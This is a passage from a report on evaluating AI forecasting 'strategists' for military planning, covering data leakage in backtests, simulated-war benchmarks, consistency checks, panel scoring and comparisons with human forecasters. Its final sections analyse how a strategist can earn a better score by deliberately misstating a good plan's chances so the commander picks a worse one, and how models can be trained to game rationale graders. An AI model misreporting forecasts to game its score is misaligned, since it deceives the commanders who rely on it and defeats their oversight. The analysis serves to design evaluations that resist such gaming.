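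Another method looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, where memorized outcomes would end, because accuracy based on legitimate knowledge should decline gradually. Zhang and Stadie's methods detected leaks they had planted in test models. In leading commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. So leakage isn't inevitable, but a small drop doesn't rule it out, partly because reports about the last few weeks before a cutoff may not have reached the training data.

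### Why telling a model to forget does not work

Telling a strategist to answer as if it were still 2021 may not keep later events from influencing its forecasts. Li and colleagues, who questioned models about the 2026 Middle East war, cite research showing that telling models to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reliably reproduce ignorance. One likely reason is that the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training. A model trained on reports that a government fell in 2022 may leave out that fact and still give too much weight to the government's weaknesses in 2021, as a historian might.

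A model's denial that it knows something is not good evidence either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, said it had no record of a meeting between President Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The paper acknowledges that this could have been a good guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a possible visit.

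Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that a model has no later information. Some cutoffs cover only the main stage of training, and the developer may add newer material afterward. A model's standing instructions can also contain later news. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The safest boundary is the model's release date, provided the developer hasn't updated its instructions since.

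Developers could avoid the problem by training a model only on text that predates the test events. A model trained on text from before 2014 could forecast a decade of later wars without having read about any of them. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, where backtesting is routine, recommends training data with strict publication cutoffs for each test period. This method depends on correct dates, and a web page first published in 2013 may contain a paragraph added in 2020.

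Zhang and Stadie object that a model trained only on old text would be too outdated to stand in for the one under test. The objection is sound if the army wants to know how good its current strategist is. The army could still use the older model to test whether a way of searching for evidence or combining forecasts works across many wars, but it would then have to assume that the method works as well with a newer model.

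The remaining option is to ask only about events after the strategist's release. Li and colleagues came close to this. They chose a war that began after their models' training cutoffs and questioned the models as of 11 moments in its first days, showing them only news from before each moment. But one war provides little independent evidence, and such a test is soon out of date. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that events that were in the future for last year's models are in the training data of this year's.

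Backtesting therefore saves much less time than it seemed to. With about five new international crises a year, a strategist released six months ago has two or three clean ones to be tested on. An army could have tested it on the same crises by asking for forecasts as they happened. Backtesting still lets the evaluator add questions that nobody thought to ask at the time, and compare several versions of a system on the same day.

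### Forecasting a simulated war

ForecastBench-Sim, from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasters on new games of Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on Civilization, so a strategist cannot have read about the wars it is asked to predict. Computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies, make alliances and fight. The evaluators stop a game at turn 60, give the forecaster a written report on each civilization and ask what will happen later, such as whether one side will capture a city from another. They then resume the game to find out.

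Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) published the first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* in June. It had 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 games, looking up to 210 turns ahead. Among nine selected models, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The same models made almost no mistakes on questions about what the reports said, which suggests the difficulty was in forecasting, not reading. Across about 30 models, the rankings correlated at 0.43 with rankings on real-world questions from ForecastBench and at 0.48 with an index of general capability.

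Those 4,655 questions concern only 11 games, so they provide as much information as a much smaller number of independent questions. If score differences within a game had a correlation of 0.1, that number would be about 108. But the evaluators can create as many new games as they like, which isn't possible with wars.

Evaluators can also replay the same game many times from one point. In a later version of the test, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) continued each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60 with different random numbers. If two civilizations are at war by turn 120 in 600 of those continuations, the probability of war was about 60%, and evaluators can score a forecast against that figure instead of a single outcome.

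Scoring forecasts against many continuations of a game, rather than a single outcome, removes most of the luck from a comparison. Suppose the true probability of an event is 60%, and one strategist says 65% while another says 50%. The evaluator would need many questions to see which is better if each were scored on a single outcome. Measured against the true probability, their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the first is better by 0.0075 on this question alone. All 8,000 continuations took about three hours on 27 cloud computers. A strategist that understands one game may not understand another, so the evaluator still needs a variety of games.

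The 24 models in the later version forecast Freeciv events badly. On 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, their average squared error against the true probability was 0.141, and the best model's was 0.103. A forecaster that used only the average probability of similar events in the other games would have done better, at 0.074. Always saying 50% would also have beaten every model, partly because the evaluators had chosen questions spread evenly around 50%. On a separate set of rare events, with an average true probability of 2%, each model's average forecast was between 13% and 34%, high enough that an army acting on such forecasts would be on alert most of the time.

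The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Lee and colleagues set them to their lowest available level of reasoning, and the reports left out details of the game, including the map. The base rate also drew on thousands of continuations of other games, which the models had not seen. A strategist with experience of the game and time to think might do much better.

### Whether simulated skill carries over

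The later version added two other simulators, one of a city and one of an epidemic. Models' combined scores across all three had a rank correlation of 0.86 with general capability. They also agreed well with rankings on two tests that use real events, Metaculus's FutureEval (0.90) and Prophet Arena (0.86), but less well with ForecastBench (0.37). Much of this agreement may arise because more capable models do better at most things. After adjusting for general capability, the three correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, all too uncertain to rule out zero. Scores in Freeciv, the only one of the three simulators with wars, had the weakest correlations with general capability, with just 0.18 on its main set of questions.

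There is better evidence that some errors carry over from simulations to real events. When models forecast quantities in Freeciv 150 turns ahead, about 56% of outcomes were above the level the models gave only a 25% chance of exceeding. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical US measles outbreaks, where 82% of outcomes at 20 weeks were above that level. If a strategist underestimates the upper end in a simulated war, an evaluator therefore has reason to check for the same error in its forecasts of real wars.

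Simulations can also settle "what if" questions, because the evaluator can copy the saved game, change one thing and play both versions.

In the June trials, the change was either making one civilization a republic or giving it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better when they took the change into account, improving their Brier scores by 0.013 to 0.062. But in a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.5 scored worse on forecasts that supposed a switch to a republic (0.360) than on ordinary forecasts (0.169). Lee and colleagues described these trials as demonstrations.

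The later version tests "what if" forecasts on the epidemic instead. Models read about an outbreak on day 20 and predict new infections if a quarter, half or 90% of the population receives a vaccine the next day. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But on the same outbreaks without vaccination, only seven of 24 beat a forecast from textbook equations.

A planner has to compare actions in this way, but an epidemic, unlike an enemy, does not deliberately counter a vaccination campaign. The civilizations in Freeciv react to one another, but they follow rules written into the game. A strategist that learned those rules could forecast well in the game without being able to anticipate an enemy who studies its habits and changes tactics.

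War games with human or AI players could provide less predictable opponents. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes language models playing open-ended war games alongside people or against them. Such games would be harder to score because someone has to judge what each move achieves. If the same language model played both the adversary and the strategist, it might forecast well by predicting what it would do itself.

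### The FOCUS program

US intelligence agencies tried scoring people's "what if" forecasts before language models were good enough to make them. In 2017 IARPA, which ran the 2011 forecasting tournament, announced a program called *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. After an intelligence failure, analysts often conclude that a different method would have worked. FOCUS was meant to test how accurate such conclusions are, because there was little evidence either way. Hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, including games of Civilization played by computers.

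IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary gives no figures. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports some results from an IARPA-funded competition of the same kind. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on "what if" questions about simulated games such as Stratego. The researchers then tried various ways of combining the team members' answers.

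Compared with counting everyone equally, giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what happened in the games made the teams' "what if" answers worse by 0.0019. Giving more weight to people who closely followed the recommended method improved the answers by 0.0052. These differences are too small to support much on their own. But weighting by accuracy should have helped if forecasting what will happen and forecasting what would have happened were nearly the same skill.

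### Checking forecasts for contradictions

An evaluator can find some errors before anything happens. Suppose a strategist gives a 40% chance of an attack by June and, when asked separately, a 30% chance of an attack by December. Any attack by June is also an attack by December, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first.

This contradiction is certain to cost the strategist accuracy. Compare its answers with a forecaster that says 35% to both questions.

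| What happens | Sum of squared errors for 40% and 30% | Sum for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by June | 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.850 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |
| Attack between July and December | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.650 | 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545 |
| No attack this year | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.250 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |

The consistent answers score better in every case, so the evaluator can mark the strategist down in January without knowing which one will occur.

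Similar checks work on conditional forecasts, including those whose conditions never occur. Suppose a strategist gives a 70% chance of war if the adversary mobilizes and 20% if it does not. If the strategist also gives a 10% chance of mobilization, its overall probability of war should be 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%. If it instead answers 50%, which would require a 60% chance of mobilization, the evaluator knows that at least one of the four numbers is wrong, but not which one.

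Lee and colleagues proposed checks of this kind for "what if" questions about simulated worlds, and other researchers already use them on language models' forecasts of real events. The evaluator should ask the related questions in separate sessions, because a strategist that sees them together can adjust its answers to fit one another.

Consistency checks are better for rejecting bad strategists than for choosing good ones, because passing is weak evidence of skill. A strategist that gives every war a 1% chance and every peace a 99% chance will always pass. Developers can also add a step that adjusts the probabilities until they agree, which would prevent the guaranteed losses without teaching the strategist anything about the adversary.

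### Scoring against a panel

When a question will take years to settle, an evaluator can ask a panel of trusted forecasters to study it, then score the strategist by how close its probability is to theirs. The panel might meet a few weeks after the strategist makes its forecast, with more time and newer intelligence. It could also consider questions that no event will ever settle, such as whether an earlier ultimatum would have prevented an invasion.

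If the panel's probabilities are accurate, scoring against them removes the luck of a single outcome, as replaying a simulated game does. If they are wrong, the evaluator rewards the strategist for sharing the panel's mistakes. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 40% and the panel estimates 20%. A strategist that also forecasts 20% gets a perfect score, while one that correctly forecasts 40% is penalized 0.04. Panel scoring is therefore least reliable for strategists that are better than the panel, which are the ones an army would most want to use.

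A panel of both superforecasters and subject-matter experts seems sensible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall in a 2022 tournament on risks such as nuclear war and pandemics, where 169 participants answered 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Panel members should give their probabilities before seeing the strategist's answers, because a persuasive explanation could move them toward the forecast they are supposed to be judging.

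A panel could instead grade the strategist's reasons. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyze the explanations people wrote in US intelligence forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared the case with similar past cases and weighed conflicting arguments. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one person speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last comparable launch had been in 2017, an approach that tends to produce better forecasts.

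Features like these can be scored on the day of the forecast, and they may also help with "what if" questions. In the competition that Widmer and colleagues studied, giving more weight to people whose writing showed signs of weighing opposing views improved the teams' answers by 0.0041. But those people were not trying to impress a grader. A developer could easily train a language model to mention past cases and write "however" more often without improving its forecasts, so the evaluator would have to keep checking the grades against real outcomes.

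An evaluator choosing among the four methods has to trade speed against realism.

| Method | Speed | Risk of leakage | Closeness to real war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtesting | Hours, once the questions and saved web pages are ready | High for events before the model's release, low for later ones | High, because the wars and leaders are real |
| Simulated worlds | Hours | Low if the worlds are new and private, though models may know the game's rules | Low, because the worlds are simple and opponents follow fixed rules |
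| Consistency checks | Minutes | None, because there is no outcome to leak | The questions can be about a real war, but the check never compares the answers with it |
| Panel scoring | Days to weeks | Low for future events if the strategist cannot see the panel's answers | The questions can be about a real war, but the score measures agreement with people |

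## How well people and AI systems forecast wars and crises

An AI strategist is worth consulting only if its forecasts score better than those the army already has or could easily get, for example from its own analysts, a team of superforecasters or a simple statistical model.

### How good the best human forecasters are

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence about how well people forecast. Its volunteers answered hundreds of questions between 2011 and 2015, mostly about events between a month and a year away. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate would lie between 10% and 90%, so nobody could score well just by dismissing unlikely events.

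*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) collects the project's main results, which Tetlock expresses as percentage reductions in Brier score. The project's combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd's combined forecast by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If the crowd scored 0.20, the superforecaster teams would score between 0.10 and 0.12.

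The comparison closest to an army's situation involved professional analysts with access to classified information, who traded in a prediction market inside the intelligence community. Tetlock says his project beat them by 25% to 30%. If the analysts' market scored 0.10, the difference would be 0.025 to 0.03, and detecting it would take roughly 150 to 220 independent questions. Tetlock was describing his own team's results, and the analysts were trading alongside their regular jobs, but the comparison still suggests that classified information does not guarantee better forecasts.

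Forecasters who did well one year also tended to do well the next. Across all the project's forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, so someone two standard deviations better than average one year would typically be about 1.3 standard deviations better the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

That 70% is surprisingly high, because a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27% of the top 2% in the top 2% if scores were normally distributed. The most likely explanation is that superforecasters worked in teams with one another the following year, and teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Part of their continued success therefore came from having good colleagues. An AI strategist's record similarly reflects the whole system that produced it, including its search tools and any people who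 helped.

In a later IARPA tournament, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions during 2018. Once 20 questions had resolved, people's records predicted their later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did. But until about 40 had resolved, the most useful part of the record was the number of forecasts someone had made, not their accuracy. Making many forecasts is a sign of effort in a volunteer but not in an AI system that updates on a timer, so an evaluator has to wait for the system's accuracy scores.

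### Analysts, officials and statistical models

In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning they gave probabilities closer to 50% than their knowledge justified, especially on harder questions and those most important for policy.

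These results do not show that the analysts would have beaten the superforecasters. Analysts largely chose what to forecast, and a report might include many safe predictions, such as that a stable government will survive the year. Tournament organizers deliberately left such questions out.

For a 2025 study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgments from nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and too often judged statements to be true. Two minutes of training reduced the problem.

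The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well, and colleagues reviewed their reports. Friedman's officials answered survey questions alone and quickly, and many of the questions were about present facts rather than future events. Because the two groups did different jobs, there is no single figure for how well analysts forecast, and an army would have to measure its own staff's accuracy.

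Statistical models are another standard for comparison. VIEWS, a conflict-forecasting project at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has run two contests for them. In the first, teams predicted how much violence would rise or fall in African countries between October 2020 and March 2021. A simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry. In the second, 13 teams predicted how many people would die in armed conflict each month from July 2024 to June 2025, by country and by small squares on a map. They had to give a probability for each possible death toll, because most places have no deaths in most months and a few have thousands.

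An AI strategist could easily enter a contest like this, because the outcomes come from a public database and the models' forecasts are on file. Death tolls matter less to a commander than an adversary's next move, but a strategist that cannot forecast them better than a model based on past death tolls has not shown that it can predict where violence will rise or fall.

### Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters

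In March 2026, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of the best AI system on ForecastBench's market questions. They scored 80.3 on the Brier Index and the AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Those figures convert to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

By July, superforecasters had lost their lead over AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi AI's system was the first model to rank above them on market questions. On questions built from data series, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table.

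"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal." If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap in the superforecasters' favor at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest superforecaster lead that the test was too small to detect. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

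The change came sooner than forecasters had expected. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many respondents doubted that beating the baseline would mean much. They noted that AI does well on weather, sports and finance, where data are plentiful, and worse on geopolitics, where they are not. One added that with several systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

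### The dispute over a fair comparison

The argument became public on 2 July, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). He relied partly on what company founders had told him, including one whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money had less reason to tell him, so such stories are weak evidence of how good the typical system is.

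Good Judgment's Warren Hatch replied that nobody had measured what Alexander was claiming. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he points out that the questions superforecasters answered in 2024 and those newer AI systems answered had none in common. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty to make up for this. But the gap on market questions in March was only 0.02, so an adjustment error of 0.01 would have been half the gap.

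The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone. If teamwork had helped them as much as it helped the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, their Brier score on market questions would have been about 0.030 instead of 0.039. The improvement would probably have been smaller, because the 0.039 is based on the median of many people's forecasts, which already provides some of the benefit of a team.

Hatch's objection is strongest on geopolitics, policy and strategic risk, where he says no one has run a head-to-head contest. He proposes one with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and says the leading AI companies have not accepted his invitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's planned fall round could settle part of the dispute, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

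The Metaculus contests between professionals and AI systems meet most of Hatch's conditions. Metaculus selects ten professionals for their past accuracy and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picks by their scores on other questions. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts, so they could not copy them.

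Metaculus scores the bots on a yes-or-no question as 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table converts each season's average score into an example in which the professionals gave 70% to the right answer.

| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent bot forecast | Professionals significantly ahead? |
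|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A larger bot team would not have helped, since the combined forecast of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

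These contests are the best answer to Hatch, because the bots and the Metaculus professionals forecast the same questions at nearly the same time. He responds, correctly, that these professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters. But they clearly beat the bots in three earlier seasons, so nearly matching them is an achievement.

The contests do not settle the argument about geopolitics, though. The 99 spring questions covered 17 categories, including sports, space and cryptocurrencies, and one of Metaculus's typical examples asked how many cars Tesla would deliver. If Metaculus had divided the questions evenly among the categories, about six would have been about geopolitics.

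AI systems have also begun to win open contests against people. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. A month earlier, bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such successes "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head tests, but he thinks AI is close to the best human forecasters. He did not think so a year earlier, and has since worked with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

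De Neufville also disputes that geopolitics requires a kind of judgment AI lacks. He thinks people often use judgment because they don't have time for a full analysis, whereas an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Results from the Good Judgment Project partly support his view. When its forecasters recorded which of their training principles they had used, only comparison with similar past cases was significantly linked to better forecasts, and a fast researcher can find more such cases.

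Past cases help less when an adversary does something new, which is the situation Hatch has in mind. The Financial Times tested a narrower version of his claim by comparing an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices, according to Good Judgment. Superforecasters did better than both. But the test had nothing to do with war, and its sample was tiny because it went back only to November 2024 and the US central bank schedules eight rate decisions a year.

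### What happens when the questions are about war

Li and colleagues' study of the 2026 Middle East war is the most direct test so far. At each of 11 moments, they gave five models up to about 120,000 tokens of news, roughly the length of a long book. They scored each forecast as one minus the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Higher scores are better, and a model that always forecasts 50% scores 0.50.

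| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks, such as attacks on tankers and gas production | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation and the entry of other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models trace economic and logistical consequences more reliably than they read ambiguous political intentions. This is plausible, but the choice of questions may explain much of the difference. One economic question was whether attacks on oil tankers could lead to significant volatility in oil prices, which hardly anyone would doubt. If eight of the nine economic events happened, a forecaster who said 100% every time would score 0.89. The study did not compare the models with human forecasters or a statistical model, so we can't tell whether the political questions were harder for AI in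 particular or for everyone.

The models did worst on 3 March, after nine countries had become involved and Israeli troops had entered Lebanon. All five predicted that the war would probably spread further. They averaged 0.55 on that day's three questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35, well below the score for answering 50% every time. Some of the escalation they predicted may have come after the scoring cutoff, which was about two weeks later.

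A few days earlier, on 27 February, the models had disagreed about whether an attack was coming. American forces were massing while diplomats reported progress at talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks a lot of weight and treated the buildup mainly as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the buildup had become too large for the United States to back down. The United States and Israel attacked the next day. One correct forecast does not show that Claude is better at telling a bluff from a real threat, especially since it did so badly on 3 March. To find out, an evaluator would need many such standoffs, including ones that ended peacefully.

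### When the sources favor one side

A strategist's forecasts also depend on whose reports it reads. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues tested this in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), using 111 Polymarket markets on the war in Ukraine. Of these, 65 were about whether one side would take or hold territory by a certain date. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini) predicted future market prices, sometimes from the market's data alone and sometimes with English-language news, a war map and traders' comments as well.

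The models' forecasts of Russian captures averaged 2.0 percentage points above the later price with only the market's data, and 3.4 points above it with the English articles. When the articles raised a forecast of capture, the change was in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. A fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes, made the same mistake about as often, which suggests that the bias came from the articles. In the models' written reasoning, "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times and "if Ukraine succeeds" never appeared.

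Adding Ukrainian military sources, such as daily reports from the General Staff and posts by frontline bloggers, reduced the bias toward Russia in all three models. That bias accounted for only 2% to 9% of the models' total error, and the improvement in average error was not statistically significant. The extra sources also made forecasts about diplomacy worse.

Khandoga and colleagues measured this bias against market prices because only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved yes, too few to compare forecasts with outcomes reliably. The prices were themselves about 3.5 points too high relative to the outcomes. If both figures are right, the models that read English news overestimated the chance of Russian captures by about 7 points. The estimate for the prices is less certain than it looks because the calculation treated 382 price readings from 65 markets as independent.

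A bias like this would be dangerous in a planner but hard to notice in its Brier score. When about 5% of attempts to take a town succeed, overestimating each attempt's chance of success by 7 percentage points adds only 0.005 to the score, and an evaluator would need roughly 220 independent questions to detect the bias from the score. Comparing the strategist's average forecast with the share of towns that fell would take only about a quarter as many. The evaluator should also make this comparison separately for each side's attacks, since a strategist that overestimates the enemy's chances and underestimates its own side's could look accurate on average.

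### Wars that get little coverage

Models may do even worse on wars that English-language media barely cover. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, found that Israel had about 64 English-language articles per conflict event and Myanmar had 0.29. She then tested two models on predicting whether conflict deaths in a country would rise by more than 30% from their recent level within 30 days. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 of the cases.

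The models were Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024 and far behind the systems available in late 2026. In the main test, Nemkova gave them only the country and the dates. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, including Myanmar, Yemen and Somalia. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel in October 2023.

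A simple statistical model did better overall. It used 11 facts about the previous 30 days, such as the number of deaths and whether violence was rising, but not the identity of the country. Nemkova measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a forecaster catches most escalations without raising many false alarms.

| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Statistical model | 0.402 |
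| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.333 |

The comparison was uneven because the statistical model had recent data and the language models did not. But when Nemkova gave the language models the trend in conflict events over the previous three months, their scores fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. The language models still lacked the death counts that the statistical model used.

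These results are little guide to how accurate a current system with web search would be. They do show that an evaluator should check whether any system makes the error of treating countries as permanently dangerous or permanently safe. A strategist that always gives Yemen a high risk and Poland a low one may be unable to predict which months in Yemen will be worse than the month before, so the evaluator should score each country's forecasts separately.

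### What general scores imply for military questions

A good general forecasting record is some evidence of military forecasting skill. In the Good Judgment Project, people who were accurate on some kinds of geopolitical question tended to be accurate on others. AI systems may be less consistent. In Metaculus's spring contest, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions about quantities but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, which include many questions about an adversary's moves. Metaculus warns that the samples were small.

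An overall score can also hide a weakness on military questions. Suppose a strategist beats the comparison forecaster by an average of 0.01 on 90 questions about economics and elections, but does worse by an average of 0.05 on ten questions about war. It is still ahead overall, by 0.004. An army that looked only at the overall score would choose this strategist, even though the comparison forecaster was much better on the questions the army cared about.

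The gap may be larger for conditional forecasts, which planners need most. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) was published. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, though he considered it equal or better on ordinary ones. The institute was working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

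No one appears to have published a comparison of current AI systems with either full superforecaster teams or intelligence analysts who can see classified reports, using the same questions about wars. The comparison with analysts would be the most useful to an army, and only an army or an intelligence agency could run it.

There also doesn't seem to be a large test of AI forecasts about individual battles or an adversary's next move. An army could include questions about both in the one-year test on active conflicts described earlier, and collect forecasts on each question from the AI strategist, the army's own analysts and a statistical model.

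## Scoring forecasts about the strategist's own plans

When a commander chooses between two plans, the evaluator can score only the forecast for the plan that the army follows. A strategist can therefore earn a better Brier score by giving worse advice.

Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. The strategist knows this, and the commander picks whichever plan has the higher forecast.

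| | Honest forecasts | False forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for plan A | 60% | 4% |
| Forecast for plan B | 5% | 5% |
| Plan the commander picks | A | B |
| Real chance of success | 60% | 5% |
| Strategist's expected Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0475 |

After the false forecasts, nobody tries plan A, so nobody learns that the 4% forecast was wrong. The forecast for plan B is accurate, so the strategist looks well calibrated. Over 20 decisions like this one, an honest strategist would average 12 successes and a Brier score of 0.24, while the dishonest one would average one success and a score of 0.0475.

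The lie works because an honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is best when either victory or defeat is nearly certain. With two plans, lying improves the strategist's score whenever the plans' chances of success total less than 100%, so the problem arises mostly when the commander has few good options.

An AI strategist could come to do this without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen, including selection among models and economic competition. For example, developers who keep whichever version scores best may end up with one that underrates uncertain plans.

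Other scoring rules have the same weakness. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the commander always picks the plan with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the best plan is chosen.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that shows why measuring the strategist's edge over a comparison forecast doesn't solve the problem either. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The comparison forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert's edge is zero. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert's expected edge is (2/3 − 1/3)², or about 0.11. The expert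 therefore gains by steering the company toward the option that the comparison forecast misjudged.

The solar and wind example is a decision market, in which people bet on what would happen under each option and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and suggested canceling all bets on the options not chosen. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that bettors then lose no money by lying about those options.

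### Sometimes following the worse plan

One remedy is to give every plan some chance of being tried. Suppose the commander follows the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, using a random draw. The evaluator then divides the Brier score by the probability of the plan that the army followed. The strategist's expected score is

0.9 × (A's score / 0.9) + 0.1 × (B's score / 0.1),

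which is just the two Brier scores added together. Honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Saying 4% for plan A raises A's expected score to 0.5536 and the total to 0.6011. The strategist can no longer gain by changing which plan the commander prefers.

Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question on each exam. Students who know which question it will be will neglect the rest, but if any question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more, they will prepare for all of them.

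The drawback is that the army sometimes follows a plan it believes is worse. In the example, the overall chance of success falls from 60% to 54.5%. If the commander follows the worse plan only 1% of the time, the chance of success is 59.45%, but on the rare occasions when that plan is followed, its forecast's score is multiplied by 100. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe a version in which people trade contracts. A contract that would normally pay $1 pays $100 if the plan had a 1% chance of being chosen, so a trader's result depends heavily on luck.

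Random choice would also produce scores slowly. An evaluator needs 348 independent forecasts to detect an edge of 0.02. If less-favored plans were chosen 1% of the time, collecting 348 results on them would take 34,800 decisions. At 10%, it would take 3,480.

The strategist also has to believe that the commander will act on the random draw. Hudson notes that people often cannot commit to taking a very bad action at random, and may not know the exact probability that they would take it. An army could reasonably choose at random between two supply routes that its staff think are about equally safe, but it would be much harder to justify attacking a fortified city because of a random draw.

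### Rewarding results as well as accuracy

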